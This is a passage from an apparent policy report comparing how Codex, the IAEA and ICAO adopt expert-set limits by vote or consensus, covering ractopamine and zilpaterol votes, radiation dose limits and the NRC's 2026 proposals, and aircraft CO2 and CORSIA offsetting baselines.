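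Since 1995, Codex has had four Statements of Principle on the role of science that address such disputes. The first requires standards to rest on "sound scientific analysis and evidence", as quoted from the Codex manual by the industry body HealthforAnimals. The second allows Codex to consider "other legitimate factors" relevant to consumers' health and fair trade. The third concerns labelling. Under the fourth, states that agree on the necessary level of health protection but disagree about other things may abstain from accepting a standard without necessarily preventing its adoption.

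Later criteria narrowed the second principle. When setting a worldwide standard, Codex should consider only factors that members can accept worldwide. European consumers' dislike of growth promoters does not qualify, because exporting countries reject it as a reason. This restriction makes some sense, since without it any national preference could block a standard for everyone. But it also lets states that disagree with a value keep it out of the discussion.

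The fourth principle works like an opt-out, a state's right to declare that it will not apply an adopted standard. It suits disputes in which all sides accept the safety assessment, so it was a poor fit for the ractopamine dispute, where EFSA disputed the assessment itself. It also offers little protection in a trade case, since the SPS Agreement refers to Codex standards whether or not the state has accepted them. Codex later drafted guidance on applying the principles, with a decision tree. Leprêtre (2024), a food standards specialist, reports that members agreed in 2023 to pause this work until the chairs of Codex meetings had more experience.

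### The contested votes

The first of these votes came in July 1995, months after the SPS Agreement took effect. The Commission adopted limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. The EU already banned meat from cattle treated with the hormones, and the United States soon challenged that ban at the WTO.

Bovine somatotropin, another growth-related drug, raises milk production in cows. It reached step 8 in 1995, but the Commission held it there. It was still there 17 years later, when the Commission asked JECFA for an updated review. Opponents cited animal health, animal welfare and possible antimicrobial resistance. The United States and others answered that these issues were outside Codex's mandate and that no food safety questions remained.

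The Commission put off a decision on ractopamine when it reached step 8 in 2008, and again in each of the next three years. According to the American Institute in Taiwan's *EU Opposition to Maximum Residue Levels (MRLs) for Ractopamine in Codex* (2012), the EU first tried to stop the limits in the veterinary drugs committee, then blocked them in the Commission. In 2011 the chair ruled against a vote because most members favoured consensus. The United States objected, and members then voted by secret ballot on whether to hold one. Fifty-nine were in favour, 68 were against and nine abstained.

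A year later Ghana asked for a vote, and the EU asked for a secret ballot. Members approved the secret ballot by 92 votes to 41 and agreed by 68 to 64 to vote on adoption. They then adopted the limits by 69 to 67, with seven abstentions. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012) confirms this count. If one supporter had changed sides, the vote would have been tied.

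The evidence on the proposed limits had not changed since the previous year, and the American delegation reported no substantive change in positions. But attendance rose from 136 members in 2011 to 144 in 2012. Because the ballots were secret, nobody can tell whether the newcomers decided the result or some members changed sides. The 69 states that voted yes were about 37% of Codex's membership.

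The dispute over zilpaterol followed a similar course. JECFA proposed limits, and by 2022 there was agreement on its risk assessment, according to the chair of the veterinary drugs committee (University of Reading, 2022). That November, 87 members voted to adopt the limits at step 5. Supporters then tried to go straight to step 8, which required the two-thirds vote that Wearne had described. They needed 87 votes and got 84, Agri-Pulse reported. At least three members that had voted for the limits therefore did not vote for the shortcut, and final adoption was delayed another year. The EU, voting as a bloc, cast 27 votes against the shortcut.

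In November 2023, Wearne asked the Commission to discuss JECFA's assessment first, then the options for managing the risk, and then the decision. Members accepted the assessment almost unanimously, although Thailand and others wanted it to cover more organs. The United Kingdom, with support from China, proposed a footnote that would allow trade in meat from treated cattle only by mutual agreement between the countries concerned. Some members saw a chance of consensus, but others feared that a footnote would create second-class standards. The chair reported that FAO and WHO lawyers generally advised against notes that reflected how members had adopted a standard.

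Members did not agree on the footnote, so they voted by show of hands. They advanced the limits to step 8 by 86 votes to 51 and adopted them by 88 to 49, with 11 abstentions each time. China's delegation called the outcome "the failure of Codex", according to Food Safety News' *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter* (2023).

All three adoptions depended on the simple majority rule.

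| Vote on adoption | For | Against | Share of votes cast | Votes needed for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth hormones, 1995 | 33 | 29 | 53% | 42 |
| Ractopamine, 2012 | 69 | 67 | 51% | 91 |
| Zilpaterol, 2023 | 88 | 49 | 64% | 92 |

None of these limits would have passed under a two-thirds rule, and the zilpaterol limit would have fallen four votes short. If the EU again cast 27 votes as a bloc in 2023, it accounted for more than half of the opposition.

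More recent sessions seem to have been calmer. In Codex Alimentarius' *The Commission proves yet again that working together produces results for all*, Codex Secretary Sarah Cahill says that the November 2025 session went to plan. The following session adopted further limits for veterinary drugs, according to Keller and Heckman's *Main Outcome of the 49th meeting of the Codex Alimentarius Commission*.

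### What the votes changed

Both sides described the 2012 vote as a test of whether politics had overridden science, and they reached opposite conclusions. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* quotes an American cattle industry official who thought Codex had shown its trust in science, and a consumer advocate who thought trade concerns were "trumping science". Lin also treats the dispute as a leading example of the politicisation of science.

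In 2004 JECFA recommended limits of 10 µg per kilogram for muscle, 40 for liver and 90 for kidney, and the Commission adopted the same limits eight years later. The zilpaterol limits that passed in 2023 were also JECFA's. States with strong commercial interests fought over these limits for years but did not bargain them up or down.

This is partly because members at step 8 were voting on whether to adopt JECFA's limits, not choosing among several numbers. A compromise figure would also have been of little use to either side. Exporters wanted a standard they could cite at the WTO, and a figure without JECFA's support would have been easier to attack. Opponents wanted no standard, and a limit of 5 instead of 10 would still have undermined a total ban. Even the British compromise of 2023 concerned trade and left the limits unchanged. An assembly might well behave differently if it had to choose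 a point on a scale and its members wanted different points.

The states decided whether and when to adopt a limit. The last step was delayed by four years for ractopamine and by at least 17 for somatotropin. During that time, countries without the means to assess a drug themselves had no international limit to use. Keeping the experts' number unchanged is a limited success if states can leave it unused for that long.

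Adoption also did little to change the opponents' own rules. Soon after the 2012 vote, EU farm ministers defended their ban and questioned Codex's procedure, according to University of Reading's *Council Minutes, 24 and 25 September 2012* (2012). Agence Europe's *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine* (2012) reports that they formally deplored the decision in October. By December, Russia had imposed zero tolerance for ractopamine, which restricted American beef and pork, according to a fact sheet from the U.S. Embassy Moscow (2012). After the zilpaterol vote, the EU said it would still refuse meat from treated animals, and the United Kingdom said its own law prohibited the drug.

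The earlier hormone dispute had already shown that a government might accept trade retaliation rather than change its policy. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the European ban in 1998 because the EU had not based it on an adequate risk assessment. The EU kept the ban even after the United States and Canada imposed retaliatory tariffs the following year.

Taiwan is a partial exception. It is not a member of Codex, but later in July 2012 its legislature made it possible to allow ractopamine residues in beef, and the government then set the limit at Codex's 10 µg per kilogram. The United States had been pressing Taiwan on the subject for years, so the Codex vote was probably only one reason for the change.

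The United States, on the winning side, did not adopt JECFA's numbers at home either. Its limits for ractopamine in muscle are 30 µg per kilogram for cattle and 50 for pigs, three and five times the Codex limit. Its limits for liver are 90 and 150, compared with 40 in the Codex standard. A government that insisted on following the science therefore still had room to judge for itself how much residue to allow.

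Lin is right that trade interests shaped how states behaved, and that the WTO's use of Codex standards gave them a reason to fight. But the evidence does not support the broader claim that the science was politicised. State interests determined whether a limit passed, while states left the experts' estimate and choice of safety margin unchanged. Lin proposes improving how Codex obtains and uses scientific advice, with more openness and stronger safeguards against conflicts of interest.

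The 2023 session suggests that the order of discussion can also help. Once members had dealt with JECFA's assessment separately, it was clear that most of the 49 opponents accepted the safety finding and objected to growth promoters for other reasons. In the ractopamine debate, doubts about the heart study had been mixed with objections to the drug itself for years. Separating the two kinds of objection in 2023 made it much clearer what the states were voting on, though they still did not reach a consensus.

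## Nuclear safety: states approve standards by consensus and apply them by choice

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which some proposals use as a model for an AI agency, also passes expert advice to governments for approval. Its safety standards rarely cause disputes like those at Codex. States approve them by consensus, and a government that dislikes one can usually leave it out of its own law.

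### How the IAEA makes a standard

IAEA safety standards have three levels. The Safety Fundamentals state general principles, the Safety Requirements set out what governments and operators must do, and the Safety Guides recommend how to do it. *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*, a guide by the British nuclear regulator ONR, notes that Requirements use "shall" and Guides use "should".

The IAEA's drafting manual (2020) divides the process of developing a safety standard into 14 steps. An agency staff member manages each draft, usually with help from outside specialists. Committees of senior experts, whom member states may nominate, then review it. Separate committees cover nuclear, radiation, transport and waste safety, and emergencies. All member states can comment on the draft before the committees review it again.

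The IAEA's Director General appoints the members of the next body, the Commission on Safety Standards. They include senior officials responsible for safety rules in their own countries, so the Commission falls between a purely expert body and a meeting of national delegations. According to IAEA slides, it endorses Fundamentals and Requirements for approval by the Board of Governors, and Guides for issue under the Director General's authority. States therefore approve the main duties through the Board but leave most of the technical detail to officials.

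The Board consists of 35 member states with one vote each. The outgoing Board designates 13 of them, largely for their advanced nuclear technology, and the IAEA's full membership elects the rest. Most decisions need only a simple majority, and the Board votes when states are divided. In June 2025 it declared Iran in breach of its nuclear safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. It approves safety standards by consensus, however, after a process that the IAEA says takes several years. By then, national regulators have had several chances to object.

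Approval does not make a standard binding on every member. Under the IAEA's Statute, as quoted by agency staff members Colgan, Delattre and Pinak, the standards apply to the IAEA's own operations and, at a state's request, to that state's nuclear activities. States must also follow them in projects that the IAEA assists. Beyond that, the IAEA calls regulating safety "a national responsibility", and many governments choose to copy the standards into their own rules.

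### From radiation science to a dose limit

Limits on radiation dose have followed this route for decades. Regulators state them in millisieverts (mSv), a unit that weights radiation by the harm it is likely to do to the body. People receive an average of about 2.4 mSv a year from natural sources. The usual limits on additional exposure are 1 mSv a year for the public, not counting medical treatment, and an average of 20 mSv a year for workers.

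The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, which the General Assembly set up in 1955, consists of scientists who represent member states. It estimates how much harm radiation does but does not recommend limits. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent expert body, recommends limits based on these estimates and other research. The IAEA incorporates the ICRP's recommendations into its Basic Safety Standards, a set of Requirements that it last revised in 2014. Seven other organisations, including the WHO, co-sponsor the standards. National governments make the final decision on limits.

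| Source of the limit | Workers (mSv a year) | Public (mSv a year) |
|---|---|---|
| ICRP, 1977 | 50 | 5 |
| ICRP, 1990 | 20 on average over five years, at most 50 in any one | 1 |
| IAEA, 2014 | 20 on average over five years, at most 50 in any one | 1 |
| United States, since 1991 | 50 | 1 |

The ICRP bases its advice on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is free of risk. The ICRP estimates the added risk of fatal cancer at roughly 5% per sievert (1,000 mSv). A worker who received 20 mSv in a year would have an added risk of 0.02 × 5%, or 1 in 1,000. For a member of the public who received 1 mSv, the added risk would be 1 in 20,000.

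Whether those risks are acceptable is a value choice. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains in a 2026 proposal that in 1991 it set the worker limit so that the risk of dying from a cancer caused by radiation at work would roughly equal the risk of death in other industries. This reasoning is unusually clear for a safety limit, because anyone can see which risk the NRC treated as tolerable and argue for a different comparison.

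New evidence has also changed the dose limit. In the 1980s, researchers reassessed data on survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan and found that the risk from radiation was several times higher than the ICRP had assumed. The ICRP responded by cutting the limit for workers from 50 mSv a year to an average of 20, and the IAEA and the European Union followed.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept its annual limit of 50 millisieverts, citing its own regulatory experience. In 2012 its commissioners rejected a staff recommendation to start work on a lower limit. The staff then consulted the public on a wider update of the radiation rules, but most commenters did not support it, largely because they doubted that the safety benefits justified the cost. The NRC dropped the project in 2016. An American worker can therefore still legally receive two and a half times the ICRP's average limit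 every year, and no international body can prevent it.

This freedom is probably the main reason states rarely fight over limits at the IAEA. A government that wants a different limit can adopt one at home, whereas a Codex standard can be used against it in a trade dispute. The officials who comment on drafts and sit on the committees also tend to come from the agencies that will apply the standards, and most of them already work with the ICRP's system. And the limits cost operators little, because workers at nuclear plants typically receive doses far below them. The lack of conflict is therefore weak evidence that the IAEA's procedure would protect a limit chosen by experts if a lot of money depended on it.

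### The amendment that failed after Fukushima

States did fight over a proposal that was both legally binding and expensive. The Convention on Nuclear Safety is a binding treaty, but it relies mainly on peer review, in which governments report on the safety of their reactors and question each other's reports. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and more than 160,000 people fled nearby towns. In December 2013, Switzerland proposed amending the Convention.

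The IAEA's *Diplomatic Conference to consider a Proposal by Switzerland to amend the Convention* (2015) contains the text of the proposed amendment, which would have required countries to design and build nuclear plants with the aim of preventing accidents and, if one happened, avoiding releases that cause long-term contamination off site. The most contentious part was that these objectives "shall also be applied to existing plants" in order to identify and carry out appropriate improvements. The amendment contained no numerical limit, so states had no expert figure to accept or reject.

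At a review meeting in spring 2014, two thirds of the parties present and voting agreed to call a conference on the amendment. According to a report on Swissinfo, the United States complained of being ambushed by the vote. The conference would have needed the support of two thirds of all parties to adopt the amendment, according to *Switzerland achieves majority in favour of improving the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2014), published by the Swiss regulator ENSI. That meant 52 of the 77 parties. But the states that prepared the conference wanted it to proceed by consensus, which gave every opponent a veto.

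The United States and Russia led the opposition to the amendment. Opponents argued that ratification by national parliaments would take too long and delay improvements (Nasralla, 2015, *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*). Some diplomats also feared that a stricter treaty would discourage countries already reluctant to submit fully to peer review.

Cost was another obstacle. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* noted that more than half of the world's 438 reactors were at least 30 years old. Before the conference, diplomats had described China and India as somewhat supportive, since safety features cost less in new reactors than in old ones. The proposal would have changed less for EU members, which, as the German Environment Ministry pointed out, had already adopted similar objectives in European law in 2014. States' positions thus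 roughly matched their likely costs, although some also raised the fair technical objection that the duty to upgrade old plants was ambiguous.

Switzerland decided not to force a vote. In ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, the regulator's director, Hans Wanner, explained that opponents could have refused to ratify the amendment even if a majority had adopted it. Many reactors would then have remained outside the stricter rules. Rafael Grossi, who chaired the conference and later became the IAEA's Director General, also warned against a "two tiered" system.

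On 9 February 2015, all the parties present instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety. The declaration is more specific than the Swiss text about new plants in one respect, because it also covers early releases and releases large enough to require long-term protective measures. It is weaker on existing plants. Governments are to assess safety regularly and make improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable", so each government judges which upgrades are worth the money.

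The declaration is not legally binding. The parties agreed to report on how they apply its principles, starting at the 2017 review meeting, and asked the IAEA's Commission on Safety Standards to consider adding the technical elements to the agency's standards. Wanner called this a success, while Bloomberg described the Swiss initiative as "quashed". Switzerland got most of its objectives into an agreed text but lost the obligation that would have made them enforceable, so both descriptions are partly right.

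### An inspection threshold that has not moved

A threshold can also stop matching the evidence when no state demands a vote. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. To decide how much missing material its inspectors should be able to detect, it uses a figure called a significant quantity, the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded".

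The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* lists the current significant quantities as 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a weapon without further enrichment. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, the value is 75 kg of uranium-235. The figures allow for material lost during processing, so they are larger than the amount in a finished bomb.

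The IAEA took these values in the 1970s from its Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a group of outside experts. They seem to come from a 1967 report by another group of experts for the UN. In 1994 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, argued that a country could build a bomb with far less. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats the NRDC's proposal to cut the values to about an eighth, or roughly 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235.

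The criticism has force because the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki in 1945 contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and weapon designs have improved since then. If the test is whether a bomb "cannot be excluded", the figure should reflect what a skilled designer could do. But 8 kg is more defensible if the IAEA's main concern is a country making its first bomb and losing some material in the process. The right number therefore depends both on physics and on a policy choice about which kind of bomb-maker the IAEA wants to guard against.

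A lower figure would also be harder to apply. Suppose a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium a year and its operators can measure the total to within 1%. The measurement error is then 8 kg, or one significant quantity. If the IAEA cut the significant quantity to 1 kg, the same error would equal eight significant quantities, and inspectors would need much better measurements, more surveillance or more visits to meet the same goal. This difficulty is a reason to be open about what inspections can detect, but it is not evidence that a bomb needs 8 kg.

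The IAEA apparently accepted part of the criticism. According to an August 1994 Wall Street Journal headline cited by the NRDC, the agency considered its own plutonium threshold too high, yet its 2022 glossary still gives 8 kg. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* also found that the IAEA's detection goals had not changed some fifteen years after an earlier critique, although the agency no longer applied them everywhere. Experts can leave a number in place for decades, especially when changing it would make their institution's task harder.

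### One government reopens the science

The radiation limits have faced a different kind of pressure since May 2025, when President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations. *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025) states that excessive caution has held back nuclear power, and it sets a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050. It also states that the models behind the radiation rules "lack sound scientific basis." The order required the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and the rule that operators keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when doses are already below the limits.

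Only a few years earlier, in 2021, the NRC had rejected similar demands in three petitions to abandon the linear model. Some supporters of the petitions believed that small doses of radiation are beneficial, but the NRC found no compelling evidence for this. It also defended ALARA as a requirement to make reasonable efforts to reduce doses, not every possible effort.

The cancer risk from small radiation doses is uncertain and hard to measure. According to figures the NRC cites, about 20% of Americans will die of solid cancers, or about 2,000 in a group of 10,000. Chance alone would typically move that total up or down by about 40. If each person received an extra 10 mSv, the linear model would predict only about five more deaths. A study would need more than 2.5 million people for the predicted increase to be twice the chance variation, and differences in smoking or diet could still hide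 it.

Such uncertainty allows a government to prefer another model, but the NRC kept the linear model in the rule it proposed in July 2026 because no well-supported alternative was ready for use. It also found no scientific basis for a dose threshold below which radiation poses no cancer risk. One analysis it cited concluded that any such threshold could not be higher than 10 mSv, far below the annual limit for workers.

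The NRC proposed to abolish ALARA. Instead, operators would have to take specified precautions as doses approached the limits. The basic dose limits would stay the same, but operators could apply for higher limits for the public in individual cases, and workers could exceed some annual limits if their doses over several years stayed low enough. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described the proposal as potentially the most significant revision of these standards since 1991.

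The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended the change as "just removing the ambiguity" in McDermott's Associated Press article *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026). The NRC argues that ALARA had become an expectation to reduce doses whenever possible, whatever the cost, and that companies differ widely in how much they spend on it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), accuses the agency of bending to political pressure, but notes that the NRC had confirmed the underlying science. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, warned that people living near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses than they do now.

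The critics are right that the proposal accepts more risk. If harm is proportional to dose, as the NRC still assumes, reducing doses below the limit prevents some cancers. The NRC may reasonably decide that a reduction costs too much, but that is a judgment about acceptable risk, not a correction of the science. The NRC also estimates that the proposal would save only about $9.5 million a year across the whole industry, although it could not put a figure on every benefit. Nieh expects little change at existing large reactors and thinks the main benefit is a clearer path for companies that design new ones.

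Meanwhile, political control over the process had increased. The NRC (2026) acknowledged in a February 2026 letter to state radiation officials that its new rules were now subject to presidential regulatory review, which had changed how and when it could consult outsiders. *NRC Mulls Changes to Radiation Safety Requirements* (Zhang, 2026) reported in March that the Energy Department had already removed mentions of ALARA. That month, Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported that NRC officials still expected to finish their rules by the order's deadline of 23 November. By September, the planned date for the final radiation rule was 17 February 2027, according to a timeline by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

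The IAEA's Basic Safety Standards and the Convention on Nuclear Safety both include the principle of keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable. The NRC maintains that its new system would satisfy both without using that phrase. Other governments that disagree cannot overrule the NRC, but under the Convention they can question the United States at the next review meeting.

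## Aviation: a two-thirds vote with a right to opt out

A government can usually depart from an IAEA safety standard without formally declaring it, but in civil aviation it has to notify other states, because aircraft certified in one country fly to many others. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, also decides by vote more readily than the IAEA does. Most interests coincide on safety standards but often diverge on environmental limits, and ICAO uses the same procedure for both.

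### How ICAO adopts a standard

The Chicago Convention of 1944, which created ICAO, puts technical rules in annexes that the organisation can change without a new treaty. ICAO maintains over 12,000 standards and recommended practices in 19 annexes, and typically takes about two years to turn a proposal into a new rule.

Proposals can come from a state, an international organisation or one of ICAO's own bodies, according to *Making SARPs*, a guide by the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA). The Air Navigation Commission, ICAO's main technical body, must approve the work before a panel of specialists starts drafting. States nominate the commissioners and the ICAO Council appoints them, but they act independently, as ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission* explains. The Commission had 19 seats until June 2026, when it grew to 21, according to ATC News' *International community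 enhances governance of global aviation* (2026).

According to the Polish Civil Aviation Authority, the Commission then reviews the draft, states and international organisations comment on it, and the Commission reviews it again. If the Commission has no objection, it recommends the standard to the Council, which votes on it. For environmental standards, a separate Committee on Aviation Environmental Protection (CAEP) does the technical work.

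The Council consists of member states elected every three years by the Assembly, ICAO's full membership. Some seats are for states "of chief importance in air transport", some are for states that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and the rest ensure that every region is represented (Uniting Aviation's *The ICAO Assembly has elected this new Council for a three-year term*). On 20 November 2026 the Assembly added four members, bringing the total to 40, according to ATC News' *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council* (2026).

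Under Article 90 of the Convention, a standard needs the votes of two thirds of the Council, which is now 27 of 40. The Council then sends it to all member states. It takes effect after three months, or longer if the Council so decides, unless a majority of states (97 of 193) register their disapproval. So 27 governments, or 14% of the membership, can adopt a standard even if 96 states object. This is tacit acceptance, as at the International Maritime Organization, but blocking a standard is much harder.

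### The duty to declare a difference

A state that disagrees with a standard can still refuse to apply it at home, but Article 38 requires the state to notify ICAO of any difference between its own practice and the standard. For an amendment, the state must give notice within 60 days of adoption, and the Council must immediately inform all other states, according to the treaty text in *Chicago Conference* (2013).

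If an aircraft failed to meet an international airworthiness standard when a regulator certified it, Article 39 requires the certificate to list the shortfall. Under Article 40, the aircraft then needs permission from every foreign state it enters. A government that opts out of such a standard can therefore relax it for domestic flights with fairly few drawbacks, but its airlines can no longer count on flying those aircraft abroad.

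Article 38 relies on states to report where their practice differs from ICAO standards, but a state with too few inspectors may not know. ICAO therefore audits states' safety oversight, which IFATCA's *How ICAO works* lists among ICAO's main activities. Auditors check whether a country has the necessary laws, licensing system and inspectors, and ICAO publishes the results. A good result means that the state can enforce the standards, not that every aircraft meets them. Other governments can also act on weak oversight. The American aviation regulator does its own checks against ICAO standards, and airlines from a country that fails cannot open new routes to the United States.

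For 2024, 128 of the 138 states in ICAO's calculation, or about 93%, complied with emissions reporting. Their data covered 99% of emissions, and ICAO estimated the figures for the other ten states (Uniting Aviation's *Airlines are about to receive their first carbon offsetting requirements*). Reporting takes little effort, so this is weak evidence of how states would treat a more demanding standard.

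### A safety number that suits almost everyone

The minimum vertical distance between aircraft shows why governments and industry can often agree on safety standards. Altimeters are less precise in thin air, so controllers used to keep aircraft 2,000 feet apart above 29,000 feet. Better equipment made 1,000 feet feasible, and between 1997 and 2005 aviation authorities adopted it over the North Atlantic, Europe and the United States for heights up to 41,000 feet.

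ICAO stated that it would tolerate five fatal accidents per billion flight-hours from a loss of vertical separation. In a system with 100 million flight-hours a year, that would be one such accident every two years on average. Engineers could then work out how accurately aircraft had to hold their height for a separation of 1,000 feet to meet the target. ICAO made its value choice openly, as the NRC did when it set its dose limit for workers.

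Airlines gained because that band now had 13 cruising levels instead of seven, so more flights could use the heights where they burn the least fuel. Controllers could handle more traffic. Manufacturers could design equipment to one specification and sell it everywhere. Regulators had a risk target they could monitor, and a state that approved poor altimeters would have endangered its own passengers as well as other people's. Some groups gained more than others, but hardly anyone would have been better off with a different vertical distance between aircraft in each country.

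Interests align less closely on the age limit for airline pilots on international flights. Airlines wanted to raise it from 65 to 67, which would have eased pilot shortages. The 2025 Assembly left it at 65, and ICAO said this was because the medical evidence was inconclusive, according to AirlineGeeks' *Unanimous Support for CORSIA at ICAO General Assembly*. The burden of proof therefore fell on those who wanted to raise the limit. Even airlines that dislike the current limit benefit from a common one, because a pilot whom only one country accepts is of little use on an international route.

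### The aircraft CO2 standard

A limit on aircraft emissions benefits the whole world, but its cost falls on the manufacturers with the least efficient models. The Assembly asked for a CO2 standard in 2010, and CAEP spent six years developing one. Governments nominate the experts who sit on CAEP, and industry and environmental groups take part as observers.

The committee needed a fair way to compare a business jet with a long-haul airliner. ICAO's *Climate change technology standards* describes the committee's method. The manufacturer determines how much fuel the aircraft burns per kilometre of cruise at high, medium and low weights, and averages the three results. An adjustment for cabin size credits designs with more room for passengers. The limit depends on the aircraft's maximum take-off weight.

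Suppose an airliner burns 3.0, 2.7 and 2.4 kg of fuel per kilometre at the three weights, and the limit for an aircraft of its size is 2.8. If we ignore the cabin adjustment, its average of 2.7 passes. If ICAO tightened the limit by 10%, to 2.52, the manufacturer would have to cut fuel use by about 7% to comply.

CAEP modelled ten levels of stringency. The standard it recommended in February 2016 was stricter for large aircraft than for small ones, and stricter for new designs than for models already in production. The Council adopted it in March 2017. It applies to new designs from 2020 and existing ones from 2023. Manufacturers must stop making non-compliant models in 2028 unless they modify the designs (International Airport Review's *ICAO Council adopts new CO2 emissions standard for aircraft* (2017)).

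The committee could not use climate science to choose among the ten levels, because every cut in emissions helps and no achievable cut makes flying harmless. The choice therefore depended more on what manufacturers could build and at what cost. A limit chosen this way tends to follow improvements in technology rather than cause them. When the US Environmental Protection Agency put the same limits into American law in January 2021, it did not expect them to reduce emissions more than manufacturers were already going to.

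In 2025 CAEP recommended a tighter standard, and the Council adopted it on 27 March 2026. The limit for large aircraft of a new design falls by 10% from the end of 2031, with an easier requirement for small ones. New deliveries of models already in production must meet a stricter limit from 2035. That limit varies with the aircraft's weight, according to the technical annex to ICAO's *New aircraft will face stricter environmental standards*.

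| Maximum take-off weight | Typical aircraft | Limit for existing models from 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 46 tonnes | Many business jets, small regional jets | No change from the 2016 limit for existing models |
| 70 to 115 tonnes | Airbus A320neo, Boeing 737 MAX | The 2016 limit for new designs |
| Over 150 tonnes | Airbus A350, Boeing 787 | 2% below the 2016 limit for new designs |

The limit changes gradually between these bands. The case for leniency towards small aircraft is partly technical, because some fuel-saving technologies work less well on them, and partly commercial, because their makers have fewer sales over which to spread the cost of a redesign. Either argument would lead to looser limits for small aircraft, so those limits don't prove that lobbying weakened the standard.

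The Council set the new standard to take effect on 3 August 2026, which gave governments about four months to disapprove, and to apply from 1 January 2027. Manufacturers still have five years before new designs must comply and eight before existing models must. The long notice probably made agreement easier, as did the committee's earlier work, because the Council, like the states in Codex, received a single recommendation. Any bargaining over the percentage would have happened earlier, among the experts governments had nominated.

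### An offsetting baseline that states changed twice

States did change the number itself in CORSIA, ICAO's carbon-offsetting scheme. The Assembly created the scheme in 2016 to prevent growth in net emissions from international flights after 2020. Airlines must buy credits for emissions above a baseline, so a lower baseline means they must buy more. Each credit represents a tonne of CO2 that a project elsewhere has avoided or removed. The Assembly originally set the baseline at the average of 2019 and 2020 emissions.

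The pandemic upset that formula. International flights emitted about 606 million tonnes of CO2 in 2019 but only 265 million in 2020, according to ICAO's *CORSIA 2020 Emissions* (2021). The average for the two years is 436 million tonnes, or 72% of the 2019 level, so airlines would have had to offset part of their recovery as well as any growth beyond it.

In June 2020 the Council replaced the average with 2019 emissions alone for the scheme's pilot phase, from 2021 to 2023. Airlines for America (2020), the trade group for large American airlines, argued that the change matched what states had intended. Forecasters had expected emissions in 2020 to exceed those in 2019, and the two-year average was only supposed to smooth out small disruptions, such as a volcanic eruption that closed some airspace. The Environmental Defense Fund objected in *ICAO Council Bows to Aviation Industry Request to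 Rewrite First Three Years*, pointing out that the full Assembly had set the rule the Council was now changing at the airlines' request.

Both sides could claim to be faithful to the 2016 agreement, the critics to its wording and the airlines to roughly the tonnage that states had expected. The airlines were right about the tonnage, because with normal traffic the average would have been slightly above the 2019 level. But a baseline of 2019 emissions also meant that airlines had nothing to offset until traffic had fully recovered, and they had no offsetting requirements for any year of the pilot phase.

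The Council's change did not extend beyond 2023, so the Assembly took up the question in 2022. ICAO's *Report of the Executive Committee on Agenda Item 18* (2022) records the states' positions. The 54 African states wanted to keep the 2019 level after the pilot phase. So did a group of Arab states that included Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which cited the financial burden on states and airlines. The EU and other European states wanted to return to the original level of ambition. The United States opposed any retreat from the goal of carbon-neutral growth from 2020, and New Zealand wanted a baseline that would make airlines start offsetting within a few years.

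The Arab states also argued that a higher baseline would not make the scheme less ambitious, because its goal was to hold net emissions at the baseline, "whatever the baseline is". By that reasoning, states could raise the baseline above any future level of emissions and meet the goal without offsetting anything.

GreenAir News reported that the Council considered four options after an evaluation by CAEP and chose 85% of 2019 emissions from 2024. ICAO staff told the Assembly that the Council had chosen 85% expecting airlines to start offsetting in the 2024–2026 phase. Experts had estimated what each option would cost, but the number was a political compromise and is close to the midpoint between 72% and 100%.

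A calculation with round numbers shows what was at stake. Suppose emissions on the routes in the scheme were 100 million tonnes in 2019.

| Baseline | Level (million tonnes) | Offsets if emissions are 90 | Offsets if emissions are 100 | Offsets if emissions are 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 2019 and 2020 | 72 | 18 | 28 | 48 |
| 2019 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 85% of 2019 | 85 | 5 | 15 | 35 |

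The choice of baseline matters most when emissions are close to the 2019 level, as they were in 2024. Flights on the routes in the scheme emitted 361.2 million tonnes that year, against a baseline of 305.5 million (ICAO's *CORSIA Annual Sector's Growth Factor (SGF)* (2025)), so airlines had to offset about 55.6 million tonnes. They would have had to offset only about 1.7 million with a baseline of 100% of 2019 emissions, and about 103 million under the original average, assuming emissions on these routes fell in 2020 by the same proportion as elsewhere.

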